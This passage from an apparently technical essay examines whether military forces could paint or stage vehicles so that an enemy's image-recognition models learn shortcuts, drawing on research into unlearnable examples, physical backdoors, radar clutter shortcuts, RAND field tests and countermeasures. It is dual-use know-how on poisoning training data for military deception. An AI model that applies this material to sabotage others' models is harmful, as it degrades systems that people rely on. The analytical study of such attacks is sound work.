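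The researchers found a partial remedy in a second account under the user's control. They altered its pictures so that their features matched the user's real face, which forced the model to divide that region of feature space between two names. Protection stayed above 87% as long as less than 31% of the photographs were unaltered. The military equivalent would be hard to build, because it requires a different vehicle that looks to the model like the unpatterned launcher but that an analyst would still label as something else.

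Research on spurious correlations covers higher shares. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) gave each class in CIFAR-10 its own type of visible image damage and applied it to between 95% and 99.5% of the class. The remaining images had another class's type of damage. The table shows accuracy on test images whose damage did not match their class. The last column shows results for a second network, trained with more weight on images that a deliberately biased first network gets wrong.

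| Share of each class with its usual corruption | Ordinary training | Training that favours the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 39.4% | 59.6% |
| 98% | 22.7% | 48.7% |
| 99% | 14.2% | 39.6% |
| 99.5% | 10.5% | 28.6% |

For comparison, a network trained on images whose corruption was unrelated to class reached 80%. The losses are large, but the experiment favours the staging side more than the launcher example does, in two ways. First, all ten classes had a pattern, so the poisoned share was as high as the class share. Second, the test images carried another class's corruption, which steers the network towards a wrong answer, whereas an unpatterned launcher carries nothing misleading. The figures therefore apply better to a force that swaps patterns between its vehicle types on the first day of a war than to one that only removes them.

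Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used the background as the shortcut, which is closer to something an army could stage. Their Waterbirds dataset has 4,795 training pictures of birds pasted onto new scenery. 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 pictures show a waterbird on land. A pretrained ResNet-50 was 97.3% accurate on average but only 60.0% accurate on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

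The 60% result is disappointing for a force, because the model still got most of even the hardest group right when 95% of a class shared a background and there were very few counterexamples to learn from. When Sagawa and colleagues instead trained the model to minimise its loss on the worst combination of class and background, and stopped early, accuracy on that combination rose to 86.0%. This method requires a record of the background in each training picture. An enemy could produce a similar record for the launcher if its analysts noticed the pattern.

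These results suggest that a class share of 95% is too low for reliable denial. At 99%, the enemy would have at most 20 clean images out of 2,000.

### Removing the pattern before the model is used

A model can learn the pattern as a sign of the class, so the force must apply the pattern while the enemy collects images and remove it before the enemy uses the model. The toy classifier never misses a patterned tank, even at a class share of 95%, where it misses most clean ones. A crew that leaves the pattern on is in more danger than if it had never applied the pattern.

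Benchmarks meet this condition automatically because their test images are clean. Huang and colleagues attribute the success of class-wise noise partly to this mismatch between training and test images, since standard training assumes that both come from the same source.

On a battlefield, though, the same drones find targets and gather training data, so a launcher cannot show its pattern to a drone that is collecting and hide it from one that is attacking. The scheme needs a date that separates collection from use, such as the outbreak of war or the start of an offensive. Every unit has to remove the pattern by that date, which the enemy chooses if it attacks first.

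After that, the advantage fades as the enemy films vehicles without the pattern. Suppose the toy collection has 2,000 images of lorries and 2,000 of tanks, and 100 of the tank images are clean. The classifier recognises 31% of clean tanks. Another 500 clean tank images would raise that to 65%. At one frame per second, the enemy could film 500 images in less than nine minutes, though nearly identical frames would help less than varied ones.

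Regularly changing the pattern would probably not solve this. If the launcher looks different every month, its hull is the one thing all its pictures have in common, so the enemy's model is more likely to learn the hull.

### Comparison with a plain change of appearance

A force could also skip the pattern, keep its vehicles in ordinary paint in peacetime and change their appearance when war breaks out. Either way, the enemy's model has to recognise vehicles that look different from those in its training images.

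The pattern could work better than a repaint because it affects the enemy's model during training. A model trained on thousands of pictures of an ordinary tank has already learned its hull and gun, which stay visible under new paint. If nearly every picture had included the pattern, the model might not have learned them properly. Removing the pattern should then reduce the model's accuracy more than repainting an ordinary tank would, although none of the experiments described here compares the two on the same objects.

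Ordinary paint can also become a shortcut without any planning. If all of an army's tanks are the same green and no other vehicle is, the colour predicts the label. Whether a model relies on such a cue depends on how easy it is to learn. Nam and colleagues showed this with images in which each class of object was paired with a type of image corruption. When 99% of the images in each class had the paired corruption, the accuracy of a network trained to name the object fell from 80.0% to 22.7%. A network trained to name the corruption fell only from 99.6% to 98.3%, although the link was equally strong. A special pattern is worth applying only if it is much easier to learn than both the vehicle's shape and its normal paint.

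A plain change of appearance at the time of use has an advantage in timing, because the owner of the model has to commit to a defence first and the other side can adapt to it. People who alter their photographs have to commit first themselves, as Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. Once a company has copied a photograph, the person can no longer change the alteration in that copy, but the company can keep it until it finds a training method that resists the alteration. Waiting works because faces change slowly, so a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still recognise that person at 30. The hull of a launcher changes even less.

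The objection is somewhat weaker in war. A private person may want protection for decades, but an army could be satisfied with a few weeks of confusion at the start of a campaign. But if the launchers have displayed their pattern for five years before the war, the enemy has had that long to study it. Zhang and colleagues surveyed protective image alterations and found that researchers had tested most of them mainly against opponents who adapt little or not at all.

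Armed forces already use a similar method with radar. They keep some settings, called wartime reserve modes, out of routine use so that an enemy cannot record the signals in advance. When war starts, operators switch to these modes, whose frequencies or pulse patterns are missing from the enemy's library of known emitters. Like unlearnable paint, this method works only if what the enemy recorded differs from what it later encounters, and it loses value once the enemy has recorded the new signals.

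But the radar operator has two advantages. Changing a mode can be as simple as changing a setting, while removing paint or panels from every launcher takes time and labour. A reserve mode also reveals nothing until someone transmits it, whereas every picture of a patterned launcher includes its real hull. Reserve modes are closer to hiding than to poisoning. The visual equivalent is to keep a new vehicle, or the equipment that changes its outline, under cover until the force needs it.

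### Losing control of the class

To keep the class share at 95% in the launcher example, the force can let no more than 100 clean images out of 2,000 reach the enemy. It can lose that control in several ways.

A parade is the most obvious source of images without the pattern. If two cameras each film an unpatterned launcher for one minute, they provide 120 frames at one frame per second. The force could parade the launchers with the pattern on, but it would also have to control photographs from factories, trials, exercises and soldiers' phones.

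Exported launchers are harder to control, because foreign buyers choose their own paint and publish their own pictures. A country that sells the launcher widely may soon supply only a minority of the pictures of it.

A captured vehicle is worse still, because the enemy can remove the pattern and photograph the launcher from every angle, in any light and at any distance. Adding 2,000 such photographs would cut the class share from 95% to 47.5%. *Fawkes* acknowledges that its protection weakens when someone actively targets a particular person, for instance by following them to take new photographs. An army's newest launcher is the sort of object an intelligence service would target in this way.

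The force cannot alter photographs taken before the scheme began, so the scheme suits only new types of vehicle, and perhaps only those with new hulls, because an upgraded tank still resembles its predecessors. Nightshade faced the same problem, because clean pictures of related concepts also weakened the poison. The word "sculpture" appears in the captions of 0.032% of the LAION-Aesthetic pictures, but sculpture and its related terms together appear in 0.98%, about 30 times as many.

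What the leaked images show matters as well as how many there are. If all the clean pictures show launchers on a city street, they may not help much in finding one under trees. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports tests in which the rare group in the Waterbirds dataset contained different species in training than in testing. One leading method's accuracy on the worst group dropped by about 34.7%, although the paper's own method held up.

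The enemy also has to find the clean images among the rest. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) describes a method that treats the exceptions in a dataset much like labelling mistakes and picks them out automatically. When exceptions made up 5% of a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, about 97% of the images selected were real exceptions, but this fell to about 46% when exceptions made up only 0.5%. Preventing the last few leaks of clean images could therefore help a force more than preventing all the earlier ones.

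Finally, the enemy decides what counts as a class. If it puts its images of the new launcher in an "air defence" class with 38,000 clean images of other systems, the class share drops from 95% to 4.75%. The model can learn what such vehicles look like from the clean images, and will probably recognise the new launcher too unless it looks very different. The published categories of the Avengers Labs dataset are about that broad, though the labels may be finer.

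Broad labels also mean fewer labels, and *Fawkes* worked less well when the model had fewer people to choose from. In one test, its success rate was 68% with two people and over 99% with more than six. Even a complete failure to identify the type may not protect the vehicle, because a drone ordered to attack any military vehicle can still strike a launcher that its software labels as a tank.

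## What can be built into a physical scene

The poisons described so far are numbers that an experimenter adds to an image file. A physical pattern reaches the enemy's file only if the enemy's camera records it.

### What the camera loses

A launcher has the same paint in every frame, so it can't carry sample-wise noise, which is different for each image. *Narcissus* (2022), a paper on backdoors that work with correct labels, lists two more difficulties with physical patterns: camera sensors lose information about them, and their angles and backgrounds vary.

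Distance removes much of a pattern's detail from an image. For a camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, each pixel covers about 6 centimetres at 100 metres, so a 7-metre hull spans about 116 pixels and a 30-centimetre stripe spans five. At a kilometre, each pixel covers 60 centimetres, so the hull spans only 12 pixels and the stripes blend into a flat average colour. With a zoom lens, the same blending happens at a greater distance.

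A small image of the vehicle also leaves less room for a faint pattern. On a CIFAR-10 picture, a pattern of 8 brightness levels adds up over 3,072 pixel values to about seven times the natural variation. A hull of 12 by 5 pixels has only 180 values, so by the same rough calculation the signal would be 1.7 times the natural variation. To make up the difference, the pattern would have to be about four times as strong, or 33 brightness levels, which anyone would notice.

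The pattern doesn't have to be invisible, because a force only needs the analyst to label the vehicle correctly. Paint can therefore be much stronger than the digital limit of 8/255, which is meant to keep a photograph looking unaltered, but stronger patterns are easier to spot.

A frame in which the pattern is too small to see is effectively a clean image. In the earlier example, the launcher carried its pattern in 1,900 of 2,000 images. If the enemy filmed a third of those from too far away, the share of launcher images with a visible pattern would drop from 95% to about 63%, far below what denial seems to require. The distant frames also show the hull in less detail, so the model may learn less from them about how the launcher looks close up. Mud, snow and deep shadow can hide a pattern at any distance. A thermal camera records heat, so ordinary paint may leave no pattern in its images.

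The enemy's labels cause a different problem. If a force puts one pattern on all its vehicles and the enemy uses classes such as "tank" and "artillery", the pattern doesn't help tell the classes apart, so the model still has to learn the vehicles. Separate patterns for separate types would work better, but they have to be at least as fine as the enemy's labels. If two types of tank share a pattern, it still predicts the label when the enemy puts both in one class, but the model has to learn the real differences between them when each has its own class. In their 2026 survey of protective image alterations, Zhang and colleagues single out Unlearnable Clusters as a digital method for owners who don't know which labels the other side will use. The physical equivalent might be a separate pattern for every variant of a vehicle, which would be a lot of work to maintain.

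### Which digital methods have a physical counterpart

The table sorts the methods by whether a force could imitate them at all. The judgements are based on how each method works, because hardly any of the methods have been tested physically.

| Digital method | Closest physical equivalent | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Sample-wise noise | None | The same paint appears in every frame |
| Class-wise error-minimizing noise | A paint scheme for each vehicle type | Distance and viewing angle distort the pattern |
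| Linearly separable blocks | Large areas of contrasting colour | A hull has room for only a few blocks |
| Autoregressive noise | None that works at more than one distance | The rule links neighbouring pixels, and a pixel covers more of the hull as distance grows |
| One-pixel shortcut | None | The pixel's position depends on how the enemy frames the picture |
| CUDA and IRP | Perhaps netting that softens outlines | The blur has to differ by class and covers the whole picture |
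| Raising the Bayes error | Making one vehicle type look like another | Analysts may be fooled too |
| Gradient Canceling and the game-based attack | None | The attacker computes whole images from the enemy's training data |

Class-wise patterns and coarse blocks are the most plausible candidates for use in a physical scene, but in most digital tests they covered the whole picture, including the sky and the ground, whereas paint covers only the vehicle.

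No published experiment appears to have tested an unlearnable pattern on a real object. Zhang and colleagues list nearly 50 methods for preventing unauthorised training, with evidence of how ready each is for use, and mark none as physical. Their list of face-privacy methods includes physical ones, such as printed glasses frames and a patterned T-shirt, but these fool an already trained recogniser and don't affect its training.

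Despite its title, *An Incremental Gray-box Physical Adversarial Attack on Neural Network Training* (Al-qudah, Aloqaily and colleagues, 2023) describes a digital attack. The researchers tried to make iris-recognition networks worse overall by pasting pieces of other eye pictures into the stored training images between passes through the data. With up to 20% of the images altered per round, a combined measure of the networks' precision and recall fell by an average of only 1.2% to 1.9%. The researchers counted the small drop as a success because it made the attack hard to notice. To use this method, an army would need access to the enemy's computers and a much larger effect.

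### Printed patterns that make objects easier to recognise

The closest thing to physical error-minimizing noise is a patch meant to help image recognition. In *Unadversarial Examples*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) designed patches that make an object easier for a model to recognise, for uses such as marking a drone's landing pad.

Their algorithm starts with a trained model and keeps it fixed. It pastes the patch onto a picture from the chosen class at a random position, angle and size, then adjusts the patch's pixels to lower the model's loss. After many repetitions with different pictures, the patch works in most positions. This is the inner half of the min-min method. The algorithm omits the outer half, which trains the surrogate model on the altered images.

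Salman and colleagues printed the patches on an ordinary inkjet printer, taped them to four objects and photographed the objects in many poses with a phone. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet then classified the photographs.

| Object | Correct without the patch | Correct with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Toy racing car | 22% | 83% |
| Toy warplane | 67% | 83% |
| Coffee pot | 39% | 56% |
| Eggnog carton | 22% | 44% |

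A caption in the same paper gives the racing car's score without the patch as 27%, but the improvement is large by either figure. In digital tests, a patch covering 5% of a picture raised accuracy by an average of 31.7 points across 15 kinds of image damage. Patterns that covered whole vehicles also helped in a flight simulator, including in snow and fog.

A pattern that lowers a model's loss can still work after it is printed on a cheap printer and photographed with a phone in real light. Earlier work had shown the same for patterns that raise the loss. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, photographed adversarial images with a phone and found that the photos could still fool a classifier. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017) describes posters and stickers on real road signs that fooled one sign classifier in 87.5%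 of video frames.

Whether these patches would spoil a model's training is much less clear. The ImageNet model still misclassified 17% to 56% of the photographs with printed patches. Huang and colleagues refined their class-wise noise until their surrogate misclassified fewer than 10% of the images. This comparison slightly disadvantages the patches, because the surrogate had trained on the noise and the ImageNet model had never seen a patch. A network trained on patched objects would probably learn to use the patch more reliably.

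A more basic doubt is that a new network might learn real features from the patch. Salman and colleagues computed the patch from a fully trained model, so it may contain the features that model uses to recognize a racing car, in concentrated form. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by using a surrogate that had barely been trained. The obvious experiment is to train a network on photographs of the patched toys and test it on the bare ones. It would cost very little, but nobody seems to have published it.

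In these results, a pattern that lowers the loss also makes the vehicle easier for the enemy's existing models to recognise, so it could endanger a launcher and its crew long before the next model finishes training.

### Real objects in training photographs

There is better evidence that a network can learn a real object as a cue during training, although it comes from research on backdoor attacks. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, photographed ten volunteers indoors and outdoors, with and without seven everyday items: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They labelled the photographs of people wearing a chosen item as one volunteer and mixed them with correctly labelled clean photographs. A network trained on the mixture should identify anyone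 wearing the item as that volunteer.

When these photographs made up a quarter of the training set, six of the seven items worked 98% to 100% of the time on the VGG16 network. The network still identified people without the items almost perfectly. In a smaller test with nine object types and a smiling-face sticker, a 10% share was enough for a success rate above 90%.

The earrings worked only 69% of the time. Wenger and colleagues attributed this to the earrings' position, because the networks relied mostly on the centre of the face and little on its edges. A force would have a similar problem with a pattern at the edge of a vehicle or on a side that the camera rarely captures.

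Unlike the more successful items, the earrings also lowered accuracy on clean photographs, from 100% to 63% on a second network, DenseNet. This is probably because the network had trouble detecting the earrings, so the wrong labels interfered with what it had learned about faces. An availability attack aims for this kind of general damage, but here the damage came from wrong labels, which the staging side can't assign.

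There is less evidence for physical triggers that work with correct labels. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) is, by its own account, the first comprehensive study of them, and it covers only faces and animals. A pattern on a launcher would be easier to make work in one respect, because it has to predict the vehicle's true class, whereas a backdoor trigger has to override the features of a different class.

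Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, tested an attack meant to make a model misclassify one particular car from any angle. They used photographs of 20 real cars, with about 100 views of each car as if it were on a turntable, and gave the attacker ten views of the target car. After they altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, a ResNet-18 misclassified the car as intended in 90.13% of the views the attacker had not seen. An older method designed for a single view generally worked only near that view. Their attack had a success rate of 54.92% on five other objects, photographed in two scenes under varying light.

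A few example views can therefore be enough to plan for many others. However, only the target was physical. The poison was faint digital noise in other training images, and when Chen and colleagues compressed the training images as JPEG files, the success rate fell to 0.07%. They also digitally transformed the ten known views to prepare for new viewpoints, but this didn't help. They concluded that digital transformations differ fundamentally from physical changes. This is a reason for caution about any pattern tested only on a computer.

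### Backgrounds that mislead training by accident

The best-documented physical shortcuts arose by accident in radar images of vehicles, in which the ground around a vehicle could be used to identify its type.

MSTAR, a public dataset from the 1990s, contains synthetic aperture radar images of ten types of military vehicle. This kind of radar builds a detailed picture from echoes collected along a flight path. MSTAR has been the standard test of automatic vehicle recognition in radar images for more than 25 years, and networks now score about 99% on it. In 2004 and 2005, Schumacher and colleagues showed that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting echoes from the ground, known as clutter, which were the same in the training and test images.

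*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) repeated the test with a modern network. Shaya blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of every 128-pixel image in both training and testing, which removed the vehicle and left a narrow frame of ground. The network still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset of 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of scene, has the same weakness, with 63.3% accuracy when the vehicle was blanked out, compared with 2.5% for guessing. A network pretrained on radar images relied on the ground even more.

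Networks became much less accurate when the background changed. In one of the earlier MSTAR studies that Shaya reviews, accuracy fell to between 50% and 60% after the researchers gave the test vehicles different clutter. In another, removing the clutter cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%, almost as much as removing the vehicle, although a blank background may confuse a network just because it looks unnatural. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) adds that the problem doesn't normally show up in tests on the dataset, because the test images have the same correlation between vehicle and background as the training images.

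ATRNet-STAR gives a better idea of how much damage a misleading background does. Shaya trained networks on images from sandstone and bare soil and tested them in factories, cities and woodland:

| What the network saw | Training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Only the background | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Only a square around the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% |

The whole-image network lost 74 points in the new scenes. Removing most of the background from both training and testing recovered only 8 of them. That probably understates the effect of the background, because the remaining square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle's bounding box was only 45, so about two-thirds of the square still showed ground or shadow. Still, a network trained only on the squares did badly in new places. Much of the loss seems to occur because the new places are unfamiliar to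 the network, an effect a force would get without staging anything.

A force could exploit such a shortcut by parking each type of vehicle on its own kind of ground while the enemy is collecting images, then moving it elsewhere. This requires no paint and looks innocent. But Sagawa and colleagues' results with birds suggest that the background has to match the class in well over 95% of images, and a vehicle that travels between depots, roads and firing positions would quickly appear against other backgrounds.

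Shaya's tests of viewing angle may be more useful to a force. Shaya gave every network the same number of training images and varied the angle at which the radar pointed down at the vehicles. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83% to 89% when tested at that angle. Average accuracy was 57% when the test angle differed from the nearest training angle by 15 degrees, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

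The effect was worse when only a few vehicle classes lacked training images from the test angle. At a 45-degree gap, accuracy was 22.4% when no class had such images. When most classes had them, accuracy on the few that didn't dropped to 9.0%, and the network assigned most of their images to the classes it had seen from that angle. The network had apparently learned to use a steep view as a shortcut for predicting those classes.

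A force might therefore benefit from hiding a launcher from some angles only, for instance by parking it under a roof that blocks steep views but leaves the sides open. The enemy would still have many correctly labelled pictures of the launcher and might believe it knew the vehicle well. This is selective hiding more than poisoning, but the missing images do more harm to the enemy's model because it also trains on clean images of other vehicles. The results are for radar, with civilian vehicles, and the enemy could get the missing images by filming the launcher once from above.

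A much more famous example of an accidental shortcut is probably fictional. In the usual version, the US Army trained a network to find tanks in photographs, then discovered that it had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on gwern.net, collects versions going back to 1992 and finds no primary source. The versions also contradict each other about what the network learned, with some saying it was the angle of the shadows and another saying it was how someone had developed the film. The essay concludes that the incident probably never happened, and traces the story to a question the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. Fredkin gives a similar account in an email quoted in *machine learning and unintended consequences*, a LessWrong post. After a talk about a network that detected tanks, he suggested from the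 audience that it had merely learned the weather. The radar studies are much better evidence, because other people have repeated them.

### Making one vehicle look like another

*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* describes a poison that makes images of different classes resemble each other. Mimicry is the physical counterpart. An army might give its launcher the canopy and outline of a supply lorry, hoping that the enemy's model would never learn to tell the two apart.

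The toy case of tanks and lorries suggests that this would do surprisingly little to the model. Shape again averages +1 for tanks and −1 for lorries, with a standard deviation of 1, and the collection contains equal numbers of both. Suppose half of the tanks wear a perfect lorry disguise, so that their shape also averages −1, but the enemy labels them correctly because it followed them from their base. If f₊ and f₋ are the two bell curves centred on +1 and −1, the best classifier answers "tank" when

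½ f₊ + ½ f₋ > f₋

Subtracting ½ f₋ from both sides leaves f₊ > f₋, the same rule as for a collection without disguises. The Bayes error of the training data rises from 16% to 33% because nobody can tell the disguised tanks from lorries. But the classifier still recognises 84% of ordinary tanks, as it would with any share of disguised tanks below 100%.

Hiding those tanks would have worked better, since it lowers the figure to 74%, as in the earlier table.

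If the disguise also fools the analysts, they label the disguised tanks as lorries. The collection then contains three "lorries" for every "tank", so the classifier becomes less likely to answer "tank" and recognises only 67% of ordinary tanks. Mimicry therefore harms the model more when it produces wrong labels, as a successful decoy does.

If a partial disguise on every tank shifts the tanks' average from +1 to −0.5, the classifier's boundary moves much closer to the lorries. Once the tanks drop the disguise, the classifier recognises 96% of them and mistakes 40% of lorries for tanks. The enemy would waste ammunition, but the tanks would be in more danger than before, and so would civilian lorry drivers.

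Contradictory examples might harm a neural network more than the toy classifier, because they could interfere with the features the network learns. But Lu and colleagues' experiments with mislabelled digits suggest that networks tolerate contradictions well. Mimicry is probably more useful against a model already in use than against one being trained. A tank that looks like a lorry may escape attack today, regardless of how images of it affect later models.

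### RAND's field tests

The most careful study of adversarial patterns under military conditions comes from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues asked whether a force could hide a valuable object from automated surveillance. They tested patterns only against models that had already been trained, and did not study poisoning or decoys, but the physical problems they found also apply to attacks on training.

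Researchers drove a Jeep through open desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They placed printed patches on the Jeep and along its route, and had computed these patches with full knowledge of the three detection models under attack. When they added the patches digitally, detection fell to nearly zero. In the real footage, the patches could break up the Jeep's outline, so that one model detected it as two objects. This stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

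The RAND team estimated that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work from realistic distances, which makes it impractical for anything that moves. They also calculated that a patch that worked in 99% of frames would still let the enemy identify a vehicle once every 3.3 seconds in 30-frame-per-second video.

That last argument applies differently to training. A training pattern that showed up in 99% of a class's images would meet the standard for denying the class, even though a hiding patch fails if the enemy gets one good look. The football field doesn't carry over directly either, because a patch has to override what a trained model has learned, but a training pattern only has to be visible and consistent. Still, neither a patch nor a training pattern works if the camera can't resolve it, and 100 feet is low for a surveillance drone.

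The team's results on how much an attacker must know about the target network are more encouraging for the side staging a scene. They attacked a small network that classified CIFAR-10 pictures with 73% accuracy. With full knowledge of the network, they cut its accuracy to 8%. Without knowing its design or training data, they used a surrogate network and still cut accuracy to 18%. They warn that the surrogate may have worked so well because CIFAR-10 is very uniform.

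Zhang and colleagues at RAND simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that return a strong radar echo. Putting one on each vehicle lowered a detector's average precision, which measures how well it finds and names vehicles, from 57% to 32%. Placing reflectors at random in the scene had no effect. After the team retrained the detector on vehicles with reflectors, its score rose to 56%.

The reflectors fail as a way to hide vehicles, because one round of retraining cancels their benefit. Judging them as poison would require the retrained detector's score on vehicles without reflectors, which the team doesn't give. The reflectors would also make a poor shortcut in this set-up, since all ten types of vehicle carried the same kind, so they couldn't help a model tell the types apart.

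The RAND team generally concludes that adversarial attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk than academic research implies, and that cheaper conventional methods often work better. For example, emitters that jam or falsify a radar picture can fool both the software and the analyst. The team adds that combining cameras, radar and radio intercepts makes an attack harder still, because a printed patch has no effect on radar. The same limit applies to training images collected with several kinds of sensor, because a painted pattern would not alter any radar image of the launcher.

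### Coverings in wartime

Armed forces already cover equipment in ways that affect image recognition. Satellite photographs from 2023 showed Russian bombers with car tyres laid across their wings. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise a plane.

The tyres are meant to confuse models in use, possibly including those that guide missiles, but pictures of them would probably help the enemy train new models. An analyst can still recognise the bomber and label each picture correctly, so the next model can learn what a bomber with tyres looks like. The tyres would also make a poor shortcut for a model to learn, because the bombers were in service for decades without tyres and pictures of them with bare wings are common.

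## How the collecting side can recover the data

Unlearnable examples look promising because they have reduced image-recognition accuracy to nearly random levels in experiments. In those experiments, the network was trained from scratch on the pictures as received, using an ordinary training procedure. An army can instead start with a pretrained network, alter the pictures before training, and change the training procedure.

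### Starting from a pretrained model

Error-minimizing noise loses much of its effect on a pretrained network. Li and colleagues took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on CIFAR-10. It reached 61.82% accuracy with the noise on every image and 84.10% with clean images. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on clean CIFAR-10 images can reach about 94%, so an enemy could probably improve on both figures.

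To check that pretraining was responsible, Li and colleagues replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, one by one, and accuracy fell at each step. They also found that error-minimizing noise kept a fresh network's parameters almost still during training, but a pretrained network's parameters moved about as far as they did on clean images.

The benefit of pretraining depends on which images the network was pretrained on. On CIFAR-100, the noise lowered the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy by only 0.2 points (from 55.73% to 55.53%). On house numbers it lowered accuracy by 53 points (from 90.96% to 37.55%), perhaps because ImageNet consists of images of animals and objects, from which a network learns little about digits. ImageNet includes classes for tanks and warplanes, so the result for a military recogniser would probably be closer to the one on CIFAR-100.

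The BAIT poison held the same network to 14.40% because it avoids a weakness of the min-min method, in which the noise and the content of a picture both point to the correct label. A network that already understands the content can therefore fit the picture without using the noise, and nothing in the method makes the noise the stronger of the two. BAIT sets them against each other:

choose the patterns δ to minimise the average of L(f_θ(x_i + δ_j), j), where θ minimises the average of L(f_θ(x_i + δ_i), i)

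Here x_i is a picture from class i, δ_j is the pattern for a different class j, and θ stands for the parameters of a pretrained surrogate. The first half requires each pattern to outweigh what the network has learned about pictures from other classes. The second half is normal training, with each picture carrying its own class's pattern. The wrong labels in the first half are used only in this calculation. Every published picture carries its true class's pattern and its correct label.

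The algorithm makes the task harder in stages, aiming each picture first at the class the surrogate most easily confuses it with, then at random classes, and finally at the least similar class. With only the first stage, the fine-tuned network reached 23.68% accuracy. Just giving the min-min method a pretrained surrogate helped very little, as accuracy was still 59.84%.

BAIT relies on several assumptions about the enemy. The main tests used the same kind of network as surrogate and victim, and the victim adjusted all its layers during fine-tuning. The patterns also worked on networks with other training histories. A ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-100 reached only 20.58% accuracy, and one pretrained on house numbers reached 9.75%. But Li and colleagues also found that vision transformers resist unlearnable data better than older networks, which they attribute to richer prior knowledge. Pretrained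 models keep growing, which favours the collecting side.

### Compressing the pictures

An enemy can also change the pictures or the training procedure. Huang, Styborski and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on fully poisoned CIFAR-10 in four ways:

| Poison | Ordinary training | Greyscale and JPEG | Adversarial training | Self-supervised learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.86% | 82.40% | 89.57% | 90.55% |
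| Error-minimizing | 32.53% | 82.12% | 89.31% | 88.45% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 18.91% | 80.04% | 34.45% | 86.70% |
| Error-maximizing | 12.45% | 81.10% | 85.67% | 75.77% |
| Linearly separable | 21.47% | 79.33% | 85.67% | 88.87% |
| One-pixel | 27.24% | 72.14% | 20.10% | 87.79% |
| Autoregressive | 10.95% | 82.83% | 72.94% | 86.86% |
| CUDA | 21.89% | 21.94% | 48.58% | 66.58% |
| IRP | 10.39% | 29.42% | 32.21% | 43.24% |

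With each of the three countermeasures, training on images with error-minimizing noise gave almost the same accuracy as training on clean images.

JPEG compression divides a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine ones less precisely. At quality 10 out of 100, it removes most fine detail, including faint noise. Converting to greyscale removes any signal that consists of colour differences. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compared greyscale with JPEG at that setting. For models trained on pictures with error-minimizing noise, greyscale alone raised accuracy from 21.2% to 93.0%, and JPEG alone raised it to 81.5%. On clean pictures, greyscale lowered accuracy by 2.3 points and JPEG by 9.3. An enemy who guessed that the noise was mostly in the colours would therefore lose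 very little accuracy by removing it.

BAIT withstands moderate compression. In Li and colleagues' tests, it held the pretrained network's accuracy to 27.48% at JPEG quality 20, but accuracy rose to 68.08% at quality 10. Clean images at quality 10 gave 73.95%, so the heavier compression let the enemy recover most of the accuracy that clean images would give.

CUDA and IRP resist countermeasures much better because they blur the whole picture, differently for each class. Compression removes rapid changes between pixels, but it doesn't restore detail lost to blur or move a shifted outline back into place. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, compression didn't help against CUDA, and no countermeasure raised accuracy above 36.34% for CUDA or 22.10% for IRP. Added noise also survived countermeasures better on these larger pictures. With error-minimizing noise, accuracy recovered only to 41–50%,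 though that training set was a fifth of the usual size and would have produced a weaker model even if clean.

An enemy who knows about the blur can target it directly. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a defence called COIN, which defeats this kind of poison by applying random transformations to the pictures. The paper's poison, DUNE, combines faint noise with a slight tint. The tint adds a fixed amount to the red, green and blue values of every picture in a class, with different amounts for each class. JPEG compression preserves the average brightness of each block of pixels, so the tint survives. Wang and colleagues report that DUNE was more robust than 12 earlier poisons across seven defences.

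The table leaves out noise that is identical on every image of a class, because Huang, Styborski and colleagues consider it too easy to remove. The enemy can find it by averaging the images in the class. If a pixel varies by about 64 brightness levels from picture to picture, its average over 5,000 pictures varies by only 64/√5,000, or about 0.9 levels, while an eight-level pattern stays at eight. The average also contains the typical scenery of the class, but the enemy can tell the two apart because only the scenery is smooth.

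### Adversarial training

At each step of adversarial training, an algorithm finds the small perturbation to every picture that most increases the network's loss, and the network learns from the perturbed pictures. Developers normally use this to make a finished model hard to fool, but it also removes shortcuts that depend on faint noise.

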